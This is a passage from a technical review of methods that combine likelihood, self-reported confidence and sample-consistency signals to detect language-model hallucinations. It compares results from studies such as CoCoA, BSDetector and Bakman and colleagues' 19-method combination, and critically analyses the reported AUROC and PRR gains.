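These ranges also imply that, on any one dataset, between 0.39 × 0.21 = 8% and 0.99 × 0.56 = 55% of hallucinated questions look confident on both signals, meaning they have a single cluster and a TopK score below the median. This share is only a rough guide to q, the share of errors that look just like correct answers on every signal.

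Measuring how well semantic entropy separates right from wrong answers would require not only error counts but also the share of correctly answered questions with a single cluster. Correct answers can form several clusters too. For example, one AmbigQA question asks how many jurors sit in a criminal trial, and 6, 7, 12 and 15 are all acceptable because the number depends on the jurisdiction. A model that gives several of these answers has high semantic entropy without making an error.

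The counts also depend on the clustering method. Two long summaries can have almost the same embedding even if they give different figures for the same company, so a single cluster does not always mean that the model repeated the same error. Pawar and colleagues also tested Von Neumann entropy, which uses the similarities between answers directly, without clustering them. On Financial Summaries with GPT-5.4, it reached an AUROC of 0.750, while standard semantic entropy reached 0.492 on the same answers. A better consistency signal can therefore detect some of the errors that semantic entropy misses, which leaves less for a likelihood signal to add.

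Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the model's choice of tokens more random, lowered the share of questions with a single cluster from 0.89 to 0.79 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) classified errors without using any detector's scores. For each wrong answer, they tested whether the model knew the relevant facts or could do the necessary calculation when they removed distracting context. They also asked the model the original question six more times. The table shows their four types of error and how common each was on TriviaQA (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics) and DROP (reading comprehension with calculations). The remaining errors fit none of these types.

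| Type of error | Result of the tests | TriviaQA | GSM8K | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong knowledge | The model consistently prefers a wrong answer in the simpler test | 47.6% | 7.2% | 8.6% |
| Knowledge deficit | The model has no reliable answer in the simpler test | 37.4% | 21.0% | 24.0% |
| Context distraction | The model passes the simpler test but gets the original wrong in 5 or 6 of 6 runs | 11.2% | 47.1% | 57.0% |
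| Unstable inference | The model passes the simpler test and gets the original wrong in 2 to 4 of 6 runs | 2.4% | 20.0% | 9.8% |

Tong and colleagues expect consistency signals to work best on unstable inference and poorly on wrong knowledge, because a model can repeat the same wrong claim in every sample. They propose a perturbation detector for context distraction. It finds the keyword that most affects the model's preference between two candidate answers, removes it, and measures how the preference changes. A trained classifier turns these measurements into a score.

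Their results do not fully match these expectations. With Llama 3.1 8B, the perturbation detector did best on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.949, although only 11.2% of the errors there were context distractions. On GSM8K, where context distractions made up 47.1% of the errors, its AUROC was only 0.747. Tong and colleagues suggest that mathematical errors often arise over many steps, so removing one keyword has less effect. They also warn that the shares are not strictly comparable between datasets because the simpler test differs. The shares are therefore a weak guide to which signals will complement each other.

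### Added value over an existing signal

A more direct test is to fit a combiner, such as a logistic regression, on the existing signals and then refit it with the new signal included. The rise in AUROC on held-out answers measures how much the new signal adds. This test accounts for correlation, ties and differences in strength without assuming normal distributions, but its result depends on which signals are already in the combiner.

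Tong and colleagues' experiments show how large that dependence can be. They compared detectors with and without perturbation features on ScientistQA, where a model chooses which of two scientists fits a description. One baseline was the answer margin, a likelihood signal that measures how much more probability the model assigns to its chosen answer than to the alternative. The other was a classifier on the model's hidden states.

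| Model | Answer margin alone | Full perturbation detector | Hidden states alone | Hidden states with perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.653 | 0.908 | 0.894 | 0.910 |
| Mistral | 0.525 | 0.824 | 0.807 | 0.825 |
| Qwen | 0.586 | 0.861 | 0.762 | 0.853 |

The full detector gains between 26 and 30 points over the answer margin. It also contains features that do not come from perturbation, so not all of this gain can be attributed to perturbation. The gain over hidden states is less than 2 points for Llama and Mistral, and 9 points for Qwen.

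On GSM8K, the gain from combining signals also depends on the baseline. With Llama, perturbation alone reached 0.747, compared with 0.790 for SelfCheckGPT, which checks an answer against other sampled answers, and 0.806 for a classifier on hidden states. Tong and colleagues report that adding either kind of signal to perturbation helps, but they give only one figure, 0.821, for the two combinations. Whichever combination it refers to, the gain is 7.4 points over perturbation, 3.1 points over SelfCheckGPT and 1.5 points over the hidden-state classifier.

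Even the smallest of these gains depends on the training procedure. In a separate experiment with a different classifier, combining perturbation with hidden states on GSM8K gave 0.737 for Llama, lower than the 0.750 for hidden states alone. For Mistral and Qwen, the combination scored 1 and 2 points higher, respectively, than the better single signal.

Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, tested how much signals add to one another on long chains of reasoning. Their score, TRACT, uses features of the text, such as whether words like "maybe" and "perhaps" become more frequent and whether ten sampled chains use similar vocabulary. It ignores the steps that announce the final answer. They combined TRACT with each of seven other scores using logistic regression and evaluated each combination with four-fold cross-validation.

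The table shows the AUROC averaged over four reasoning datasets. Exact-match repetition measures how often the samples give the same answer. The middle column is an average of the study's results for the individual datasets.

| Model | TRACT alone | TRACT with exact-match repetition | TRACT with the best of seven partners on each dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 0.591 | 0.791 | 0.791 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.746 | 0.774 | 0.800 |
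| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.715 | 0.795 | 0.841 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 0.647 | 0.738 | 0.747 |
| Nemotron-30B | 0.784 | 0.857 | 0.883 |

Zollicoffer and colleagues report gains of 5 to 20 points, based on the last column. Those gains are optimistic because the researchers chose the best partner for each dataset after seeing the results. With exact-match repetition as the partner for every dataset, the gains range from 3 to 20 points.

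The baseline is also TRACT alone, so the gains measure how much the other scores add to TRACT. Someone who already uses exact-match repetition would instead need to know how much TRACT adds to that. For example, on a task that requires tracking objects as people swap them, TRACT alone scored 0.446 with Nova Pro, slightly worse than guessing. Adding exact-match repetition raised this to 0.717, and most of that improvement probably comes from the repetition.

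There is still good reason to expect little overlap between exact-match repetition and TRACT, because they use different parts of the text. In another test, the researchers replaced every final answer with the correct one and left the reasoning unchanged. Exact-match repetition then scored exactly 0.50 in all 20 combinations of model and dataset, since every sample gave the same answer, but TRACT scored above 0.50 in 19 of them.

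Some of the fitted combinations were also unstable. On the object-tracking task with Nova Pro, combining TRACT with a score based on embedding similarity gave an AUROC of 0.201. This is far below the chance level of 0.5, which suggests that the weights fitted on one part of the data did not work on the rest.

Comparing two signals side by side is a weaker test of overlap, because it shows which one is stronger but not how well they work together. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, compared P(True) with two likelihood signals on multiple-choice questions, using five open models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters. One likelihood signal used the average log-probability of the tokens in each answer option, and the other used the sum of those log-probabilities. P(True) was computed for the option with the highest average.

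For Qwen2.5-7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, P(True) reached 0.886, which was 33 points above the average-based signal (95% confidence interval 29 to 37) and 13 points above the sum-based one. On TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, P(True) reached 0.667, which was 7 points above the average-based signal and 7.5 points below the sum-based one. The two likelihood signals can yield different answers to the same question, so the comparison with the sum-based signal does not cover exactly the same answers.

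The prompt's wording can also determine whether P(True) looks useful. On TruthfulQA with Qwen2.5-1.5B, it scored 0.620 with one prompt and 0.548 with another, while the average-based signal scored 0.611.

Phalod's figures are not enough to determine how much combining the signals would help. For Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, the average-based signal scored 0.593 and P(True) scored 0.667 on the same answers. Under the normal model, the best combination would score 0.689 if the signals were independent within each class, but no better than P(True) alone if their within-class correlation were 0.55.

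A signal that performs much worse than another can still be useful in a trained combiner. With TinyLlama on TruthfulQA, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.363, compared with 0.562 for the average-based signal. P(True) therefore usually ranked wrong answers above correct ones, and reversing its order would give an AUROC of 0.637. A logistic regression could learn this reversal from labelled answers, whereas a plain average would include the misleading score unchanged. The reversed signal would be useful elsewhere only if the model kept making the same mistake about its own answers.

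## Experiments with fixed formulas that need no labelled answers

A fixed formula applies the same rule to every task, so it cannot adjust when a signal is weak or misleading. But a system can use it on a new task from the first question.

### Early hybrids

Most early hybrids paired a model's own judgement of its answer with the agreement among its samples. Chen and Mueller (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness*, introduced BSDetector, which computes

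C = βO + (1 − β)S.

O, the observed consistency, measures how similar the answer is to each of several sampled answers. It combines the contradiction scores of a natural language inference model with a yes-or-no check for matching text. S, the self-reflection certainty, comes from asking the model whether its answer is correct. A survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), gives the values as 1 for "Correct", 0.5 for "Not sure" and 0 for "Incorrect". The user has to choose the weight β, which lies between 0 and 1. If seven of ten samples support "Canberra", the model replies "Correct" and β is 0.5, the score is 0.85. The score falls to 0.60 if the model replies "Not sure" instead.

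Chen and Mueller also use the score to choose among the sampled answers. They score each one against the same set of samples, which needs only one extra round of self-reflection per candidate, and return the one with the highest score. They write that an alternative can replace the original answer only if fewer likely answers contradict it and the model is more certain of it, but the formula doesn't require both. With β = 0.5, an answer with O = 0.6 and S = 1 scores 0.80 and beats one with O = 0.8 and S = 0.5, which scores 0.65, even though more samples contradict the first answer.

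Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, weight each sampled answer by its stated confidence when measuring agreement. The score is the total confidence of the samples that agree with the answer, divided by the total confidence of all samples. If seven samples are "Canberra" with a confidence of 0.9 each, two are "Sydney" with 0.6 each and one is "Melbourne" with 0.5, the score for "Canberra" is 6.3/8.0 = 0.79. Plain agreement gives 0.70, and the weighted score is higher because the other samples have lower stated confidence.

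When all the samples agree, the formula's numerator equals its denominator and the score is 1, whether the stated confidence was 0.95 or 0.40. Unlike a weighted sum, the formula therefore cannot use stated confidence to rank the unanimous answers, which are often the largest tied group. Another method by Xiong and colleagues does not use stated numbers. The model ranks its top few guesses in each sample, and an optimisation procedure such as gradient descent turns these rankings into one probability distribution over the answers.

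In *Combining Confidence Elicitation and Sample-based Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Misinformation Mitigation*, Rivera, Godbout and colleagues (2024) combined stated confidence with sampling to help counter misinformation.

Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, replaced the samples with a second model. At the time, GPT-4 and Claude-v1.3 did not give users token probabilities, so they took the probabilities from a different, often weaker model that did, and used them to judge how far to trust the original model's answer. On 12 question-answering datasets, GPT-4's stated confidence had an average AUC of 80.5%, and a mixture of stated confidence and the second model's probabilities reached 84.6%.

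This AUC is probably the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered, on which a random ordering scores the model's overall accuracy. It is not the AUROC, because a random ordering scored about 73.5% rather than 50%. The mixture scored about 11 points above random, compared with 7 for stated confidence. The second model's probabilities alone beat stated confidence on 9 of the 12 datasets, so the mixture's gain over the better single signal is smaller than its 4.1-point gain over stated confidence.

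### Deriving CoCoA from minimum Bayes risk

Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, object that BSDetector relies on the model's ability to judge itself in words and leaves the user to choose a weight. Their formula uses token probabilities instead and has no weight. They start from minimum Bayes risk decoding, a method from machine translation that picks the output with the lowest average loss against the other outputs that the model could have produced. For an answer y, the risk is

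R(y) = average of r(y, y′) over samples y′,

where r is a loss that measures how far the two texts are apart. The uncertainty of an answer is then its risk, and each choice of r produces a different signal.

- If r is 1 when the texts differ at all and 0 when they match, the risk is 1 − p(y), where p(y) is the probability of the whole answer. This is a likelihood signal. For "Canberra", with a sequence probability of 0.7056, it is 0.29.
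- If r is 1 − s(y, y′), where s is a similarity between 0 and 1, the risk is the average dissimilarity between the answer and the samples. This is a consistency signal. If three of the ten samples differ in meaning from "Canberra", it is 0.30.
- CoCoA uses r = u(y) · (1 − s(y, y′)), where u(y) is a likelihood-based uncertainty. Since u(y) is the same for every sample, it moves outside the average, and the risk becomes u(y) times the average dissimilarity.

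With u = 1 − p, the score for "Canberra" is 0.29 × 0.30 = 0.09. The researchers tested three choices of u: the negative log-probability of the whole answer; the same quantity divided by the number of tokens, which they call perplexity; and mean token entropy, the average entropy of the model's probability distribution at each token.

The chosen loss already contains the product, so the derivation does not explain why the signals should be multiplied. The same steps with a loss of r = u(y) + 1 − s(y, y′) would give the sum of the two signals. Vashurin and colleagues acknowledge that the paper makes no formal theoretical statements, so support for the product has to come from experiments.

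Multiplying uncertainties can also rank answers differently from multiplying confidences, as the version with length-normalised probability and average similarity does. Suppose answer A has a length-normalised probability of 0.99 and an average similarity of 0.50, and answer B has 0.80 for both. The confidence product is 0.495 for A and 0.64 for B, so it ranks B as more reliable. The uncertainty product with perplexity is 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.005 for A and 0.22 × 0.20 = 0.045 for B, so it ranks A as more reliable, because one very confident signal brings the whole product close to zero.

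### CoCoA's results

Vashurin and colleagues tested CoCoA on the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Falcon 3 7B. Their datasets covered question answering (TriviaQA, CoQA, MMLU and GSM8K), translation from French and German into English, and summarisation of news articles. A separate RoBERTa model, trained to rate sentence similarity, compared the answer with each sample. They measured quality with PRR, calculated only up to a 50% rejection rate because rejecting more answers can inflate the results.

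The table shows PRR when the model always chooses the most probable next token (greedy decoding). The gain is measured against the better of the two signals being combined.

| Task | Model | Sequence probability | Consistency | Product | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Llama | 0.409 | 0.437 | 0.451 | 1.4 |
| | Mistral | 0.475 | 0.471 | 0.509 | 3.4 |
| | Falcon | 0.475 | 0.494 | 0.511 | 1.7 |
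| Translation | Llama | 0.399 | 0.421 | 0.519 | 9.8 |
| | Mistral | 0.383 | 0.392 | 0.497 | 10.5 |
| | Falcon | 0.356 | 0.416 | 0.505 | 8.9 |
| Summarisation | Llama | 0.328 | 0.024 | 0.378 | 5.0 |
| | Mistral | 0.287 | 0.051 | 0.330 | 4.3 |
| | Falcon | 0.201 | 0.226 | 0.257 | 3.1 |

The product does better than either signal alone in every row. The gain is about 10 points in translation and about 2 in question answering, although the two signals are roughly equally strong in both tasks. The signals probably overlap less in translation.

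The researchers mark improvements over the likelihood signal alone, which makes some gains look larger than they would against the better single signal. With perplexity as the likelihood signal, multiplying it by consistency raised Llama's question-answering score from 0.381 to 0.454, or 7.3 points. Consistency alone already scored 0.437, so the product improved on it by only 1.7 points.

The results are less uniform when the model's answer comes from sampling. The researchers repeated the tests on the most probable of several samples and on the sample most similar to the others. On the most probable sample, the product with sequence probability did worse than consistency alone in four of nine comparisons, including question answering for all three models. For Falcon, sequence probability scored 0.343, consistency 0.626 and their product 0.529. A formula without weights cannot reduce the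 influence of the weaker signal. The perplexity version did better. Over all three ways of choosing the answer, it beat both of its component signals in 25 of 27 comparisons, and the sequence probability version did so in 21.

Some very high scores in these tests are weak evidence for the formula. On GSM8K, the perplexity version had a PRR of 1.000 for Falcon's most probable samples, but only 20.5% of those answers were correct, compared with 77.6% under greedy decoding. Because almost 80% of the answers were wrong and only the first half of rejections counted, the formula needed only to rank every correct answer in the less uncertain half to get a perfect score.

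The paper reports no error bars. Vashurin and colleagues argue that three models and seven datasets give 21 independent runs, but the models answered the same questions, so the runs are not independent. The gains in translation are large and consistent enough that they are unlikely to be due to chance. A gain of 1.4 points in question answering is harder to distinguish from noise.

How similarity is measured can matter more than the combination. For Mistral's translations from German, the product scored 0.595 with the RoBERTa model and 0.445 with AlignScore, which rates factual consistency between texts. On summaries, AlignScore did slightly better (0.334 against 0.327). Comparing the answer with the samples also beat averaging the dissimilarity of all pairs of samples, by about 1 point on average over the greedy tests with sequence probability.

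A variant called CoCoA Light avoids sampling multiple answers at the time of use. The researchers first computed the consistency score from samples on a set of unlabelled questions. They then trained a small neural network, without correctness labels, to predict that score from the main model's hidden activations. For a new question, the system generates one answer, predicts its consistency and multiplies the prediction by the likelihood signal. With sequence probability and greedy decoding, CoCoA Light performed 1.2 points worse on average than the full version.

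### Sum against product

Vashurin and colleagues also replaced the product with a sum, u + average dissimilarity. The effect depended on the likelihood signal u. With sequence probability, the product beat the sum in 18 of 21 greedy comparisons, and the three exceptions were all on MMLU. The product's average lead was 5.6 points over all 21 comparisons and 12 points in translation. With perplexity, the average gap was only 0.1 point.

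Differences in scale best explain why the sum does badly with likelihood but not with perplexity. The researchers suggest that a sum underemphasises the interaction between confidence and consistency, but if that were the main reason, the sum should also do badly with perplexity. Two 20-token translations with average token probabilities of 0.90 and 0.85 have negative log-probabilities of 2.1 and 3.3. These differ by 1.1, while average dissimilarity can never exceed 1, so likelihood decides almost every comparison between long answers in the sum. Dividing by length reduces the two values to 0.11 and 0.16, close to the scale of the dissimilarities.

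A product doesn't have this problem, because multiplying one signal by a constant changes every score by the same factor and doesn't change the ranking. The most extreme difference was on GSM8K with Falcon's most probable samples, where the sum with sequence probability scored −0.156 and the product scored 0.498. With perplexity instead of sequence probability, the sum and the product both scored 1.000. The sums used raw values, so the experiment does not show whether a sum of z-scores would match the product.

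In the same ablation, the sum of mean token entropy and dissimilarity scored −0.331 on Llama's summaries under greedy decoding, although entropy alone scored 0.357 and consistency 0.024. Adding two signals that both rank answers better than chance should not normally produce a ranking much worse than chance. On the most probable samples, the same sum scored 0.457, slightly above the product. The negative score is more likely to come from a fault in the greedy run, such as a reversed sign, than from adding the signals.

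The researchers also report that using probabilities instead of logarithms gives similar results, which is true for perplexity under greedy decoding but not everywhere. On Llama's summaries, the product scored 0.378 with −log p and 0.031 with 1 − p. Long texts such as these summaries have such small probabilities that 1 − p is close to 1 for nearly all of them, while −log p still varies. With 1 − p, the product is therefore almost the same as consistency alone, which scored 0.024.

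### An equal-weight sum for reasoning models

The experiment by Del and colleagues tests the simplest version of BSDetector's idea on three reasoning models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B. The score is

λ · agreement + (1 − λ) · stated confidence,

with λ = 0.5, where stated confidence is again the average over the samples that give the most common answer. If two samples both answer "17", with confidences of 0.9 and 0.7, the score is (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.90. If they give different answers, the method picks one at random. An answer with a confidence of 0.95 would then score (0.5 + 0.95)/2 = 0.73.

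Del and colleagues report that in mathematics, the combined score from two samples has an AUROC 12.9 points higher than stated confidence from one sample. This gain includes the effect of the second sample. The table compares signals with the same number of samples. The last column gives the better single signal after eight samples.

| Tasks | Stated confidence, 1 sample | Stated confidence, 2 samples | Agreement, 2 samples | Sum, 2 samples | Gain at 2 samples, in points | Better signal, 8 samples |
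|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro mathematics | 0.787 | 0.811 | 0.661 | 0.855 | 4.4 | 0.849 |
| GSM8K | 0.687 | 0.719 | 0.633 | 0.777 | 5.8 | 0.775 |
| AIME | 0.664 | 0.672 | 0.826 | 0.895 | 6.9 | 0.900 |
| Average of the three | 0.713 | 0.734 | 0.706 | 0.842 | 10.8 | 0.814 |
| Average of 8 science and technical tasks | 0.738 | 0.758 | 0.666 | 0.802 | 4.4 | 0.783 |
| Average of 6 humanities tasks | 0.685 | 0.704 | 0.633 | 0.749 | 4.5 | 0.726 |

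The gain on the mathematics average is larger than on any of the three tasks because the better signal changes from task to task. Stated confidence is better on the first two and agreement is better on AIME, a contest for school students, so each signal's average is lowered by the tasks where it does worse. Choosing the better signal for each task would give an average of 0.785, and the sum's average is 5.7 points higher than that.

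The 12.9-point gain therefore has three parts: the second sample improves stated confidence by 2.1 points, choosing the better signal for each task adds 5.1, and combining the signals adds 5.7. The 5.1-point gain benefits someone who must use one signal on every task and doesn't know which will work, but it disappears for someone with enough labelled answers to choose the better signal.

AIME makes up a third of the mathematics average but has only 60 of the 2,730 questions. Its results are also unstable. For gpt-oss-20b, stated confidence from one sample scored 0.576 with a standard deviation of 21 points, which suggests that the model got very few of the problems wrong.

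The reported standard deviations come from redrawing samples for the same questions, so they measure variation from the model's randomness but not from the choice of test questions. They also shrink at eight samples, partly because each draw takes eight of the same ten answers. The real uncertainty is therefore larger than reported, especially on small tasks.

The gains outside mathematics are better supported because they are consistent across many tasks. At two samples, the sum beat the better signal on all 14 of these tasks, by between 3.1 points in business and 6.2 points in physics. Results for the individual models vary more. On each of the three mathematics tasks, the gain was about 3 points for Qwen and between 6.5 and 9.2 points for DeepSeek. Qwen's agreement signal had an AUROC of only 0.570 on GSM8K at two samples, so combining it with the other signal could add little.

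On average, the sum of the two signals from two samples also beat either signal alone from eight samples, with a quarter of the compute for generation. This matters for reasoning models, where the researchers allowed up to 60,000 tokens per sample. The result holds on 14 of the 17 tasks. The exceptions are AIME, where eight samples of agreement scored 0.900 against 0.895 for the sum, GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where eight samples of stated confidence scored 0.808 against 0.803, and law, where eight samples of agreement scored 0.668 against 0.654. The most common answer can change as more samples are drawn, which complicates comparisons between sample counts because the signals then predict the correctness of partly different answers.

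The sum's gain over the better single signal shrinks only a little with more samples, even though the two signals rank answers more alike. At eight samples, the gain was 3.8 points on MMLU-Pro mathematics, 3.7 on the science average and 4.4 on the humanities average. It fell more on some individual tasks, including law (from 4.0 to 1.3 points) and GPQA (from 3.5 to 1.3).

The researchers varied the weight λ from 0 to 1 with two, five and eight samples. AUROC was nearly the same for every value except the ends of the range, where one signal drops out. This partly answers the objection that a weighted sum needs tuning.

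The coarse agreement score probably explains some of this stability at two samples. With λ = 0.5, an answer on which the samples disagree can rank above one on which they agree only if its stated confidence is more than 0.5 higher. That seldom happens, so the sum mostly sorts by agreement and uses stated confidence to break ties. Raising λ to 0.9 hardly changes that order, and the ties return only at λ = 1. The curves also average over models and tasks, so a single task might still benefit from a different weight.

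The prompt for stated confidence also affects the baseline. The main results use a prompt that tells the model to reflect on its certainty. In a separate comparison of six ways to obtain stated confidence, this prompt scored 0.694 in mathematics, while a plain request scored 0.732. A method that makes a second pass over the reasoning and checks its steps scored 0.738. In the humanities, the reflective prompt scored higher than the plain one, at 0.714 against 0.700. A better prompt would improve both the baseline and the sum, so its effect on the gain is unclear. A second pass also requires another run of the model, and combining two samples produced larger improvements.

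The researchers also ran gpt-oss-20b with high and low reasoning effort at matched token budgets in mathematics, physics and psychology. Agreement between samples was a markedly weaker signal with long reasoning, possibly because a long chain of reasoning already rules out alternatives that would otherwise appear as disagreement. Stated confidence remained a strong signal, so a hybrid built on agreement needs stated confidence more for models that reason at length than for models that answer directly.

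### Adding disagreement between models

All the signals in these sums and products come from the model that wrote the answer, except the second model's probabilities in the mixture by Shrivastava and colleagues. The signals from the answering model can all miss an error that it repeats in every sample. Hamidieh and colleagues (ICLR 2026) add disagreement between models as a signal to catch such errors.

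In an invented example, one model answers "Sydney" in all ten samples when asked for the capital of Australia, so its internal disagreement is 0. A second model answers "Canberra" eight times and "Sydney" twice, so the cross-model disagreement, the average dissimilarity between the first model's answer and the second model's samples, is 0.8. On another question, the first model is right in all ten samples and the second agrees in nine, so the cross-model disagreement is 0.1. The sum of internal and cross-model disagreement is 0.8 for the wrong answer and 0.1 for the right one.

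A product would fail here because the first model's internal disagreement is 0 in both cases, which makes the product 0 whatever the cross-model signal is. The cross-model signal would then have no effect on exactly the errors it should catch. This is a reason to prefer a sum when one signal is meant to catch errors the other misses, even though CoCoA's product did at least as well in most tests with signals from a single model.

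The second model has to be accurate enough that its disagreement suggests an error. If it agrees with a correct answer in only three of ten samples, the cross-model score is 0.7, almost the same as for the "Sydney" error. It also has to make different mistakes from the first model, as Llama3.1-70B mostly did in the test by Tan and colleagues. If 30% of a model's errors look like correct answers on all its own signals, the AUROC limit is 0.85. A second model that repeated only 9.6% of those errors, the share in that test, and exposed the rest perfectly would raise the limit to 0.986. Real disagreement is a less reliable signal, because the second model also gets questions wrong that the first gets right.

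Shrivastava and colleagues found with GPT-4 that a second model doesn't have to be stronger than the first to be useful. Their approach also takes less computation than sampling from two models, because the second model only has to assign probabilities.

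## Experiments with combiners trained on labelled answers

A trained combiner can correct for weak or misleading signals, but someone has to grade answers first, and the learned weights may fit chance patterns in those answers.

### Training a combiner step by step

Suppose a team wants to catch a model's errors on geography questions. It collects 1,000 typical questions, has the model answer them and computes the same signals for every answer. The signals for one answer form its score vector. If the signals are length-normalised sequence probability, agreement, verbalized confidence and P(True), the vector for the answer "Canberra" is (0.84, 0.70, 0.90, 0.81). Graders label each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

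The team sets aside part of the data for testing, for example 300 of 1,000 answers, and trains the combiner on the rest. A stratified split keeps the share of wrong answers the same in both parts.

Logistic regression starts from some initial weights and improves them step by step. For example, a combiner that uses only the first two signals, with weights of 2 and 5 and a constant of −4, gives "Canberra" a 0.765 chance of being right. The cross-entropy loss measures how bad a prediction is. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the combiner gave to the true label. "Canberra" is right, so the loss is −ln 0.765 = 0.27. For a wrong answer with the same two scores, the loss would be −ln(1 − 0.765) = 1.45.

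After such a mistake, the procedure lowers each weight in proportion to the prediction error times the signal's value. That product is 0.765 × 0.84 = 0.64 for likelihood and 0.765 × 0.70 = 0.54 for agreement. For the constant, it is just the error, 0.765. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 1.94 and 4.95, the constant becomes −4.08, and the prediction for that answer falls to 0.73. In practice, the procedure sums these corrections over many answers and repeats until the total loss stops falling.

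Most combiners also have settings to choose before fitting, such as the depth of a decision tree or the size of a penalty on large weights. The team chooses them by five-fold cross-validation, without using the test answers. It divides the training answers into five parts, fits the combiner on four, scores it on the fifth, and repeats this until it has scored the combiner once on each part. It then keeps the settings with the best average score and refits the combiner on all 700 training answers. For a new answer, the system computes the same signals and the combiner turns them into one score.

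### A tuned weighted average on six question sets

Bouchard and Chauhan use a simpler combiner, a weighted average whose weights are at least 0 and add up to 1. Optuna, an open-source optimisation program, tries many sets of weights on the graded answers and keeps the set with the highest AUROC. The system flags answers that score below a threshold, which Optuna then chooses to maximise F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) and recall (the share of right answers that the system accepts). Optuna can instead tune the weights and the threshold together to maximise F1.

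On the tuning answers, the best weighted average cannot score below its best component, because giving that component a weight of 1 would match its score. A tuned average can still score below that component on new answers if the weights fit the tuning answers too closely or if the search fails to find the best weights.

Bouchard and Chauhan tested the tuned average on six question-answering sets with four models. It beat the best single signal in 18 of the 24 cases on AUROC and in 16 on F1. The strongest single signals were those that test whether sampled answers entail each other, except where the samples varied little.

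An early version of the study gives F1 scores for Gemini 1.0 Pro, which indicate how large the wins are for that model. The scores come from five-fold cross-validation on 1,000 questions per dataset.

| Dataset | Type of question | Best single signal, F1 | Tuned average, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | arithmetic | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| SVAMP | arithmetic | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| CSQA | multiple choice | 0.81 | 0.80 |
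| AI2-ARC | multiple choice | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| NQ-Open | short factual | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| PopQA | short factual | 0.53 | 0.49 |

The tuned average won on one set, tied on two and lost on three, so combining brought no overall benefit here. F1 also separates systems poorly on easy sets, because if a model is right 90% of the time, a system that accepts every answer already has an F1 of 0.95. On AUROC, the combiner ranked first or second on four of the six sets. The same version reports that logistic regression did worse than most of its inputs, a result that later work did not repeat.

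### Nineteen methods and 100 labels

Bakman and colleagues combined 19 uncertainty methods for answers by Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini to general-knowledge questions (TriviaQA) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Three of the methods require access to the model's internal states, so they work only with Llama. The researchers used 100 labelled answers to prepare the scores and fit the combiners. They tried several combination rules on raw scores, z-scores and scores calibrated with isotonic regression. The table shows the PRR of the most informative combinations.

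| Scores and rule | TriviaQA, Llama | TriviaQA, GPT | GSM8K, Llama | GSM8K, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Raw, plain average | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Raw, linear model | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Normalised, plain average | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Normalised, linear model | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Calibrated, plain average | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
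| Calibrated, linear model | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Calibrated, decision tree | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.43 |

Averaging raw scores did worse than the best single method in every column, by up to 28 points. A linear model on the raw scores did much better than averaging, since its weights can compensate for the different scales. With calibrated scores, the linear model gained between 0 and 4 points. Bakman and colleagues write that linear models on normalised or calibrated scores consistently outperform the best single method, but on TriviaQA with GPT-4o mini both models only matched it.

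The plain average of normalised scores gave less predictable results. It produced the largest gain in the table, 6 points on TriviaQA with GPT-4o mini, but lost 10 points on GSM8K with Llama. The normal model predicts such a loss when one method is much better than the rest. Weighting each method by its PRR on the 100 labelled answers recovered 4 of the 10 points.

The decision tree probably failed because 100 answers are too few for it. A single tree also gives the same score to every answer that passes the same tests, which leaves many ties.

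The figure of 100 labels excludes those used to train two of the methods. LARS, a small neural network that takes the question and the token probabilities as input, was trained on 18,000 labelled answers, and SAPLMA, a probe on hidden activations, was trained on 13,000. Both training sets included answers to TriviaQA and GSM8K questions. Bakman and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the 17 methods that need no training.

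| Scores and rule, 17 methods | TriviaQA, Llama | TriviaQA, GPT | GSM8K, Llama | GSM8K, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Normalised, plain average | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Normalised, linear model | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Calibrated, linear model | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.63 |

Removing LARS and SAPLMA lowered the best single score in every column, so one of them must have been the best method in each of the four cases. Without them, the plain average's loss on GSM8K with Llama shrank from 10 points to 3, and its gain on TriviaQA with GPT-4o mini grew to 8. The calibrated linear model gained 5, 2 and 2 points in the first three columns and lost 1 in the last.

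The linear model on 17 calibrated methods still scored 1 to 11 points below the best method from the full set. For someone who could grade thousands of answers, training one strong signal usually worked better than combining many untrained ones with 100 labels.

### Four combiners on nine datasets

The largest experiment is by Chauhan and colleagues, who tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Five of their nine datasets require short answers: BigMath and OpenR1-Math (mathematics), HotpotQA and SimpleQA (factual questions) and DROP (reading comprehension). They used 1,000 questions from each. They also pooled two sets of programming problems, 1,052 in total. For the other two datasets, the models wrote paragraphs about 500 rivers and 84 edible mushrooms.

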